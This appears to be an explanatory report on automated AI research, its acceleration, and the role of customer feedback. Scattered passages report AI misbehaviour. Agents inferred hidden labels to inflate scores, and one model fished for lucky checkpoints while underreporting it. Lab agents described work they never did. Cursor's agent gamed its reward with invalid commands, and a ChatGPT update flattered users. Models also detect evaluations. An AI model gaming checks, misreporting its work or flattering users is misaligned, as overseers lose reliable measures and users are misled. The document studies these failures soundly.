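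The Infinity Machine can propose changes to its own instructions and tools, but each change must pass a test before the system can adopt it. A change must not make results clearly worse on either familiar or unseen tasks, or raise costs to more than 1.5 times their previous level. Only one change that the system had derived from its own experience reached this test. It was a short list of advice, such as not repeating failed searches. The score on familiar tasks rose from 0.927 to 0.944, which Ganesan considers within the noise, and the score on unseen tasks was already at its maximum of 1. The change failed the test because costs rose to 2.02 times their previous level, and the original version of the system made every discovery.

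The experiment is therefore weak evidence for or against self-improvement. It does illustrate that whether a small gain is worth twice the cost cannot be decided from a test score alone, because it depends on what somebody would pay for the gain.

### Code that passes its tests

Even code that passes every test without cheating may not be what people want. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how often this happens. The SWE-bench benchmark gives an AI agent a real fault in a public software project and checks the agent's solution with automatic tests. METR asked four maintainers of such projects to review 296 AI-written solutions, without telling them who or what had written each one.

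The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their judgements. To measure that inconsistency, METR also gave them 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these, so METR treated 68 percent as a perfect result. On that scale, the agents' success rate was about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests.

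Some of the rejected solutions failed to fix the fault or broke something else. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. The automatic tests did not check for these last two problems, which matter to people who later have to change the code.

METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. Each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally have a chance to respond to criticism. Better instructions might have prevented many of the problems, though the agents would still have had to learn the standards from somewhere. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the gap may be smaller now.

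An AI company could supply this kind of criticism itself, since its own staff have to work with the code. Anthropic has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change. The company tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public website. Anthropic also says human review has become a bottleneck as Claude writes more code.

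### A closed workflow is not closed science

In *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) extend this criticism to research in general. A system closes the workflow when it can take an idea through experiments to a written, evaluated result without human help. Wang and colleagues argue that a system's results count as science only if people and tests outside the system can still prove them wrong.

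They describe three ways closed systems fall short. A system may reduce several scientific aims to one number, such as accuracy, and ignore cost or reliability. It may check its results only with related models or its own benchmarks, which can contain the same mistakes. And it may stop once it has a score or a finished paper, without giving other researchers a way to challenge the result or build on it. These failures reinforce one another, because a single number is easy to check internally, and relying on internal checks leaves little reason to show the work to anyone else.

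Wang and colleagues looked for these problems in 21 systems. They judged that 17 had the problem with aims in its strong form, 15 the problem with checks and 19 the problem with outside criticism. None had fully solved any of the three. This partly reflects their choice of systems, since they left out several that build in outside checks. One is Robin, which looks for new treatments and counts a candidate drug as confirmed only after laboratory tests.

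Outside checks may be too slow for a system that tries thousands of ideas. Wang and colleagues accept that fast work needs internal scores, and they ask for an outside check only when the system decides that a claim is true. They also want the outcome to affect what the system does next. AIDE²'s hidden grades partly meet this demand because they decided which rewrites survived, but Weco fixed them before the run began and nobody outside could challenge them during it.

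Their distinction is harder to apply to code. They exempt AlphaEvolve from the criticism because it runs its programs and sometimes has to work within the practical limits of real computers. But they give the worst rating on all three counts to AIDE, which Weco developed into the starting version of AIDE², even though AIDE also runs its programs and scores the results. Running the code therefore cannot explain why they treat the two agents differently. A better reason to trust AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule is that Google used it and could measure how much computing power it recovered.

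## Agents given an open research question

Google's engineers gave AlphaEvolve a working program and a function that scored it. Researchers often start with only a question and have to work out what would count as an answer. Two experiments in 2026 tested how well AI agents do this. In Anthropic's experiment, published in April, the agents did far better than two human researchers. In a study led by Princeton University, published in August, experts rejected both of the papers that agents wrote.

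### A weak model teaching a strong one

Anthropic's question was whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. In the experiment, the weak model stands in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

In the main task, a model reads two chatbot answers and predicts which is better. A small model labels a set of examples, with many mistakes, and a model eight times its size has to learn the task with only those labels to go on. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, score each method by how much of the gap between the two models it closes:

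gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

- W is the weak model's accuracy.
- C is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels.
- S is the strong model's accuracy with the method being tested.

If W is 60 percent and C is 80 percent, a method that gets the strong model to 70 percent recovers half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods, and the best recovered 23 percent. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and recovered 97 percent for about $18,000. The copies came up with their own ideas, ran the experiments and shared results on a forum. One idea, which recovered 75 percent, was to train only on examples whose labels matched those of similar examples, with similarity measured from the strong model's internal representations.

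The comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage. At eight hours a day, the two people would have worked about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' time, and they were tuning old methods instead of looking for new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so part of the top score may be luck. Tests on other tasks are a better guide. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method recovered 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding, the latter about twice the human researchers' best. The second-best method recovered 75 percent in mathematics but made the coding results worse.

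Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's production training system. This method estimates when the weak model is likely to be wrong and uses the strong model's own guesses to correct it. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise, because the guesses were too weak to help on the production data. Wen and colleagues suspect they obtained the guesses in too simple a way, so another attempt might work. They also tested only this method, which had recovered 78 percent on the original task, not 97 percent.

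The agents sometimes raised their scores without doing the task. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model. Agents also worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

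The copies made much more progress when the researchers gave each one a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these starting points, the copies soon settled on similar ideas, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the two people had. Asking Claude for a long list of specific ideas in advance also worked badly, partly because those ideas were similar to each other. A lab could write vague starting points before cutting itself off, but it would need new ones for each new problem.

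Anthropic suggests that having many ideas might make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are likely to work. That is plausible when a computer can score each idea using few resources. Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective measure of success, and says that most AI safety problems are not as neat.

### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two questions whose answers no program could score. The questions came from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was whether developers can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control each by changing the model's internal settings. The other was how to build a detector that, without access to the correct answers, warns when a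 model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate.

An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days. It had $3,000 to spend on AI models, separate credits for computing hardware, and access to the web. The original authors then scored the agents' papers on the conference's scale from 1 to 6, giving the personality paper a 2 ("reject") and the detector paper a 1 ("strong reject").

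The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken hardware set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. The reviewers thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches.

But the agents dropped promising ideas too soon. The one working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The one working on the detector considered six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours after small tests, and tried no others in the remaining five days. Instead, it argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

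Both agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts. The experiment's built-in reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, and neither started over. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, found that each new hypothesis was narrower and duller than the one the agent had just given up.

The agents also left most of their money unspent. One spent just over a third of its $3,000 and the other about 41 percent, although they could check their spending at any time and the researchers had encouraged them to use the full budget. One declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its AI reviewer rejected the paper again.

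Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own ways of answering the questions. Some of the faults were objective, though. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, which was enough for the conference to reject them without review.

The main runs used a single agent framework, OpenClaw, and a bug forced it to restart 19 times, losing some working memory each time. To check whether the framework had caused the poor results, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the company's own framework. This agent also relied on tests that were too small, and it too contributed nothing new. It also managed its budget badly, but by spending too fast, and used up the $3,000 in just over two days.

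Several of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. They disclosed this and recruited collaborators with other views. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the study, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan say they expect fast progress on narrow tasks but doubt it will become explosive. Before the experiment, 12 collaborators gave the agents a median 30 percent chance of writing an acceptable paper, so the rejections surprised few of them.

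The study also lacks a human comparison. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, and both projects produced a paper good enough to submit. Nobody knows how often a person with only the question and six days would do better than the agents.

### Results from newer models

Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat their study with newer models and more papers. In the meantime, other researchers have run similar tests.

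*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way of refining a trained model. Epoch AI compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 percent of that method's gains, adjusted for how much Sol's own method slowed training, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote that it was doing this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned it in its final report.

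The later models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training. Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method from memory, but neither model fully matched it.

These agents had a clear score to aim at, as Anthropic's did in April, so a clear score does not guarantee success. The results may differ because of what the agents had to beat. Anthropic's agents had to beat a week of tuning by two people, while Epoch AI picked a method that had already proved good enough to publish. Many human attempts to invent such a method presumably fail too.

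Agents have also done badly in the physical sciences. In a test reported in *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), scientists at American national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for following up existing papers and the conditions that a good follow-up must meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. The check was strict, since a paper had to satisfy every integrity criterion to pass, and GPT-6 Astra did the grading (*Beyond fabrication*, 2026). By contrast, the Princeton-led team found no misrepresented results in its agents' final papers. Its main agents were told to double-check their helpers' work, and they caught five false or invented results that way.

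*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for 12 weeks and let them criticise one another. People chose the topics and provided the computers, while the agents wrote and reviewed the studies. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Almost every result came from running code, which gave the agents a reliable way to find mistakes. However, they had few new ideas, and *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that they still needed human guidance.

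### Missing signals or unused ones

The reviews in the Princeton-led study suggest that the agents failed mostly because they made poor use of the signals they had, rather than because they lacked outside signals. The agents' own AI reviewers raised many of the criticisms that the human experts later made. A more capable model might therefore succeed without any more contact with the world, though it might fail too if a lack of outside signals were the main problem.

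| Part of the agent's paper | Human expert's criticism | AI reviewer's criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of personality traits | They seem hand-picked | They are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
| Counting typical words to measure a trait | The measure is weak and may be circular | The word list may pick up the topic instead of the trait |
| Claim that no detector could work | It is a huge leap from a few failed attempts | Six failed attempts do not establish it |

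The agents had this criticism while they still had time and money to act on it. They could also have found more realistic data on the web, as the agent in the repeat run did.

The AI reviewers lacked a good sense of which criticisms mattered most. They listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones, and they usually recommended a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. A human supervisor might have told the agents to start again. None of the papers reviewed in this study was good, so it is unclear whether the AI reviewers could have recognised a good one.

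Human feedback did not always help either. The researchers told both agents to make their papers easier to read, but the experts still found them hard to follow. This is only weak evidence, because the request came at the end and was about the writing. A better test would give some agents the experts' comments on the second day and others only more AI reviews. If both groups responded by adding caveats, a lack of expert feedback would not be the main problem.

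Anthropic's test of 129 research turning points also measures how well models use the information they have. Each model saw only the work up to the point where the researcher went off course, then proposed a next step. A copy of Claude compared that step with the researcher's. It preferred the best November 2025 model's step 51 percent of the time and the best April 2026 model's step 64 percent of the time.

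The selection favours the models because the researcher had chosen badly at all 129 moments. Suppose a researcher and a model each independently pick a good next step 70 percent of the time. The model would look much better than the researcher at the moments when the researcher picked badly, because it would still pick well at 70 percent of them, but it could do little better than match the researcher at the rest.

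The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative than either figure alone because both models made suggestions at the same points in the sessions. It suggests that models are getting better at interpreting evidence from their own experiments, although a Claude judge may prefer suggestions like its own. Choosing the next step in a session is also a smaller decision than abandoning a whole approach.

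Models also seem to be getting better at learning from experience. Kirgis and colleagues support their findings with a test in which leading models did not improve at a complex board game after 30 attempts, even with notes on what they had learned. But Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that newer models, including Gemini 4 and Fable 5.2, improve substantially over ten games.

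Models may be improving more slowly at choosing research questions than at designing studies. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. But Hall and Myers also mention a broader analysis, which found that models' ability to direct their own research was doubling every three months and already exceeded that of human experts. The value of a political science question depends on what people consider important, so models might be better at choosing questions in AI research, where they can try an idea and see whether performance improves.

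The failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 is a clearer case of a missing signal. The agents had developed their methods on small models and public data, so their scores could not have shown how weak the larger model's guesses would be on production data. Anthropic could have provided that signal without customers by letting the agents test and revise their methods on its own training system. But each test on a large model takes more compute, so the agents could not have tried ideas as freely as on the small ones.

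## AI companies, which learn from their customers

The agents in those experiments had no customers. AI companies give agents far more research to do, and much of it goes into products people pay for. The most automated research now under way is therefore also among the least isolated from real-world demand and feedback.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

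The estimate depends on the method. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

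METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that figure is right, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But it had no decisive evidence for the 80 percent, and Anthropic's own staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed.

Outsiders can't check the guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other AI developers. METR took no payment for the work, but acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. I trust the 1.9 more than the 80 percent, since the 1.9 at least comes from a stated calculation.

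Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, thinks AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress comes partly from bigger training runs and partly from better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or roughly four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra's best guess is about ten times.

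Customers presumably haven't started reporting faults ten times as fast, so if Cotra is right, waiting for their reports can't have been the main limit on Anthropic's benchmark scores. This is limited evidence against the view that research would stall without customers, because benchmark scores are the part of progress that depends on customers least.

People also still do essential parts of the work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers told METR they saw "signs of life" that it might soon. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by July.

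### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures individual tasks instead of overall progress. It estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks from staff without human intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

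Researchers also changed what they delegated over those months, so some of the improvement may come from people choosing tasks better. The average also combines very different success rates. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models.

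For the most part, people still chose the problems. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes human researchers deciding what needs doing and giving agents bounded pieces of it. The researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that people would stay ahead of AI in coming up with ideas.

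The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents, and the median answer was 40 percent. This is a rough measure of demand inside the company because the choice was hypothetical, but it is a stricter test than asking whether people like the agents.

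### Are higher scores more useful?

AP (2026), summarising METR's assessment, reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's own conclusion covered only "well-specified tasks", and METR considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, objects that such measures favour tasks a computer can mark, which are the same ones companies train their models on. He accepts that the gains are real, but argues that they don't show progress in the other skills self-improvement would require, such as choosing hypotheses. The benchmarks also have less and less room to show further gains. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn in their full title that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

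One way to test for usefulness is to count discoveries instead of relying on benchmarks. Cunningham and Rush (2026), in *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?*, a METR note from August, looked for changes in the pace of public discoveries from about January 2026. They found a sharp acceleration in computer security, some in mathematics, and no clear acceleration in making algorithms more efficient.

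People reported 6 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in all of 2025, and 39 in 2026 by early August. But a count of vulnerabilities is only a proxy for safer software. In cURL, a common tool for transferring data, 12 of the 15 vulnerabilities credited to AI were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. Across all software, the number of known vulnerabilities grew by 45 percent in the first half of 2026, while the number that attackers were known to have exploited grew by 10 percent. The extra discoveries may still be useful, because attackers may exploit some of them later, and vulnerabilities that are fixed before attackers use them never count as exploited.

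The lack of acceleration in algorithms is harder to reconcile with what AI companies report about their own research. Cunningham and Rush followed seven long-running records. One was the rating of the chess program Stockfish, which has risen by around 50 points a year through better software, with none of the gain credited to AI. Another was a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where five AI contributions accounted for a fairly small share of the progress.

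AI companies may be keeping their best improvements secret, as Cunningham and Rush point out, or people may have spent less on using AI for these problems than for security. Their note is also already out of date on one of the seven records, the exponent of matrix multiplication. It had fallen by only 0.0024 since 2010 before OpenAI's October method lowered it by about 0.12, 50 times as much. For now, that result concerns extremely large grids of numbers, so its practical use is also unclear.

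### How customers influence the next model

Studying what customers do is the least direct way to learn from them. Anthropic used a method designed to protect privacy to analyse about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. It did this partly to find out whether people with no formal coding experience could direct an agent through complex work. Such a study can show which uses are growing and who struggles, but someone still has to decide what to change.

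A company can also train on the conversations themselves. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on chats and coding sessions from its consumer plans unless the user declined. The new policy did not cover its business plans or companies that build on its models. OpenAI likewise leaves business customers' data out of training by default. Yet EconoTimes cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that business sales now bring in most of the company's revenue. So OpenAI largely cannot train on conversations from the customers who bring in most of its revenue, and it has to learn about their problems in other ways, such as complaints, sales meetings and cancelled contracts.

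Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has one of the tightest loops between users and training that any company has described. Its Tab feature suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts the suggestion with one key or carries on typing. In September 2025 the company explained how it trains the model on those choices. In its example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and staying silent earns nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

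0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making only suggestions that have more than a 25 percent chance of being accepted, so nobody has to write a rule about when programmers don't want one. Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day, and the company needed only about two hours to release a version and collect enough data for the next step of training.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. For the same amount of work, people would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with about a fifth fewer interruptions. A benchmark with known correct edits could not easily have taught the model when not to make a suggestion, because even a correct edit may be unwelcome when someone is mid-thought.

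In March 2026 Cursor described a similar method for Composer, its agent for longer tasks. The method let Cursor release an improved version as often as every five hours. The reward depended partly on what happened to the agent's edits, and the agent found ways to game this too. At first the training threw out any attempt that contained an invalid command, so the agent learned to avoid the penalty by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The signal came from real users, but Cursor's staff still had to notice, in both cases, that it had stopped measuring what they wanted, and change the reward.

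When customers leave no record that is easy to learn from, AI companies pay experts to create one. In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. OpenAI started from the nine sectors that contribute most to American output, then picked the desk-based occupations in each with the largest total wages. This is an unusually literal case of demand-pull, because OpenAI used total wages to choose which skills to measure. It needed no customers to make that choice, since wage statistics are public. But the experts had to know what good work looks like, and they had learned that in jobs outside the AI industry.

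Revenue is a more direct guide to which skills to improve. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls it his favourite "benchmark" of AI progress. Customers can stop paying for a model that scores well on benchmarks but turns out to be useless, so revenue can reveal failures that benchmarks miss. However, revenue also depends on prices and marketing, and it doesn't show a company what to fix. Sales to law firms might fall because the model invents cases, or only because a rival is cheaper.

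### When the ratings favoured flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. This is the best-documented case of customers steering a model in the wrong direction. OpenAI withdrew the update quickly, but its account of what went wrong gives more reason for caution than the quick withdrawal might suggest.

The update combined the new reward based on users' ratings with newer data and better use of what ChatGPT remembered about each person. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Memory may have made the flattery worse in some cases.

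User ratings can be a useful signal and still favour flattery if they count for too much. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and gets a thumbs-up 60 percent of the time, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and gets a thumbs-up 90 percent of the time. The honest answer wins by 0.76 to 0.66 if ratings count for 20 percent of the total, but loses by 0.70 to 0.75 if they count for 50 percent. The flattering answer takes the lead once ratings count for more than 40 percent, even if the users and the answers stay the same. Training then pushes the model towards whichever answer wins, and may push it further in that direction than any answer the users originally rated.

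OpenAI needed a different kind of feedback, and it got it after the release, when people described in their own words what the model was doing and gave examples. More thumbs-up clicks would not have helped, because they would only have confirmed that people liked the answers when they read them. OpenAI's published guidelines already told models to avoid flattery, but none of the tests a model had to pass before release checked for it.

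Before restoring the old version, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. It promised to test for flattery, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics were good, and to give some volunteers early access to new versions. It had also learned that far more people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, which made flattery more dangerous. A test written in 2024 might well have missed this, because people had barely begun to use ChatGPT that way.

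An isolated lab would not have been misled by user ratings, but any other proxy for helpfulness could have misled it in the same way. The lab would then have had to rely on people like the expert testers whom OpenAI overruled.

### Learning on the job in late 2026

At the end of 2026, AI companies have partial substitutes for continual learning, but they don't yet have a system that learns a job by doing it, as a new employee does, and passes everything it learns to all its copies.

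One substitute is to let the model keep notes or a record of earlier attempts to consult later. Judging by the board-game tests that Ou reported, this works much better than it used to. But the underlying network doesn't change, so the model can use what it learned only when it has access to the notes.

Frequent retraining changes the network itself, and Cursor has shown that a company can do it several times a day. But Cursor's users judge its output within seconds or minutes, hundreds of millions of times a day. A tax adviser's client may not discover a mistake until an audit two years later, and a company retraining a model on that result would need some way to connect the audit to the advice. The fastest feedback loops will probably appear first in work where success or failure shows quickly, which is also the work a lab can most easily practise on its own.

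Contracts are another obstacle to the explosion through deployment that Patel imagined, in which copies of an AI pool what they learn in every job. A law firm has good reasons to forbid this pooling, and the terms that AI companies now offer businesses mostly rule it out by default. A firm could keep a model that learns only from its own work, but the AI company would then earn fees while learning little from the firm. Patel nevertheless expects advanced AI sooner than he used to. According to Salvaggio, he predicted in November 2026 that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030.

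### If the best models stayed inside

Companies already use models internally before anyone else can. Including recent internal models raises the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, quoted by Cunningham and Rush, also describes measures that make the public model less effective at developing leading language models. Customers can therefore teach Anthropic little about how good its models are at AI research. Anthropic learns that from its own staff, and its progress has not obviously suffered.

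A company that kept its best models to itself could still time its training code, check proofs, and ask its engineers what problems they had run into. It could also keep selling an older model, which would bring in money and show what people wanted AI to do. How customers use last year's model is a reasonable guide to which problems to work on, since their needs don't change completely when a new version arrives.

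Use of the old model is a much worse guide to the new model's faults. The old version of ChatGPT had the same users and the same ratings button, but nothing users did with it revealed how the update would behave. Internal use reveals some faults, but staff are few and differ from typical users. If a fault appears in one conversation in a million, 5,000 employees having 20 conversations a day each would see it about once every ten days, and whoever saw it might dismiss it as a fluke. With 500 million conversations a day, users would see it 500 times a day, and some would complain in public.

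The company could have AI systems simulate users and run millions of conversations overnight. But it would have to invent those users, and models are getting better at recognising artificial situations. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) found that recent models can increasingly distinguish tests of their values from tests of their abilities, often because the setting looks fake. A model that behaves well in a test it has recognised may behave differently with a real person.

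A limited release would recover some of this at lower risk. In April 2026 Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage of Claude Mythos Preview to people finding and fixing security vulnerabilities. These users resemble the experts 3M's teams sought out, because they have difficult problems and can say exactly where the model fell short. Their feedback would not have covered how the model talks to a lonely teenager.

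A fully internal policy would therefore do more damage in some fields than in others. AI research would lose least, because the company's own researchers are its most demanding users. Medicine, teaching, law and ordinary conversation would lose more, since hardly anyone at the company works in the first three. Benchmark scores might not reveal the loss, because they could keep rising for months while the model got worse at work that nobody inside the company was asking it to do.

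## What growth models say about outside demand and testing

METR estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose almost twice as fast as before. Progress could settle at that new pace, whereas an intelligence explosion requires each improvement to bring the next one sooner. Economists use growth models to work out under what conditions that would happen. Some of these models include sales revenue or testing delays, so they can roughly show which losses would slow an isolated lab and which might stop it.

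### When research speeds itself up

In the basic model, more research effort produces more ideas, but ideas become harder to find as a field advances:

g = c × E^λ / A^β

- g is the growth rate of technology.
- A is the level of technology, such as the efficiency of AI algorithms.
- E is research effort.
- λ is how strongly progress responds to effort.
- β is how quickly ideas become harder to find.
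- c is a constant.

When humans do the research, E grows only as fast as labs hire more of them. Once AI does all the research, a better algorithm lets a lab run more AI researchers on the same chips, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if λ is smaller.

If doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast, and each doubling of efficiency makes the next improvements 1.25 times as hard to find, then each doubling of efficiency takes five-sixths as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the next two take 10 and 8.3, and infinitely many would be finished by month 72. Economists call such a point a singularity, and something the equation leaves out would have to slow progress before then. If ideas instead became 1.8 times as hard to find, the doublings would take 12,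 14.4 and 17.3 months, and progress would keep slowing but never stop.

This equation does not include customers, so a lab that could pay for electricity might meet the condition without selling anything. But the values of λ and β are hard to know. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains how researchers usually infer them from history. If algorithms have improved faster than research effort has grown, the returns to effort seem large enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of research. But the labs that produced this history had customers, rivals and a supply of new data. The estimated returns include whatever help those gave, so they could be too high for a lab without them.

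A METR note (2026) summarises *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by two METR researchers and seven other economists. They are least certain about how much the search for better algorithms would speed up as models become more capable. Shortages of any of data, computing power or experiments could cause an acceleration to fade, but the economists do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

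### The loop that needs buyers

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, where progress feeds back into research in two ways. Through the technological loop, advances in one sector make research in others more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design chips, and faster chips would let software researchers run more experiments. Through the economic loop, better technology raises output, and higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

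In a simplified version with invented numbers, a 1 percent improvement in technology makes further progress 1 percent harder, but adds 0.7 percent to research through the technological loop and 0.5 percent through the economic loop, which depends on demand. The total of 1.2 percent is greater than 1, so growth accelerates. Without the economic loop, only 0.7 percent is left and growth slows down. If the technological loop added 1.1 percent by itself, growth would accelerate even without buyers, though less sharply. Losing demand therefore stops the acceleration only if the technological loop adds 1 percent or less.

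Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. In it, automating all software research and 5 percent of other sectors led to a singularity within six years. The model includes both loops and some automation in other sectors, so this result is not a forecast for an isolated lab. A lab that improved only its software would have to wait for chip makers, which also need customers, to produce better chips.

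Without the economic loop, research budgets stop growing with output, but they don't necessarily fall to zero. In Acemoglu and Linn's equation for new drugs, research stops when the market is too small, because only sales can repay it. An AI lab, however, can keep spending as long as investors expect sales later.

### Money that arrives before the sales

Much of the AI boom was funded because of those expectations. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Construction has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, so they are spending more cash than their businesses bring in. Both earn most of their money from advertising,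 so demand for advertising is helping to pay for their AI research.

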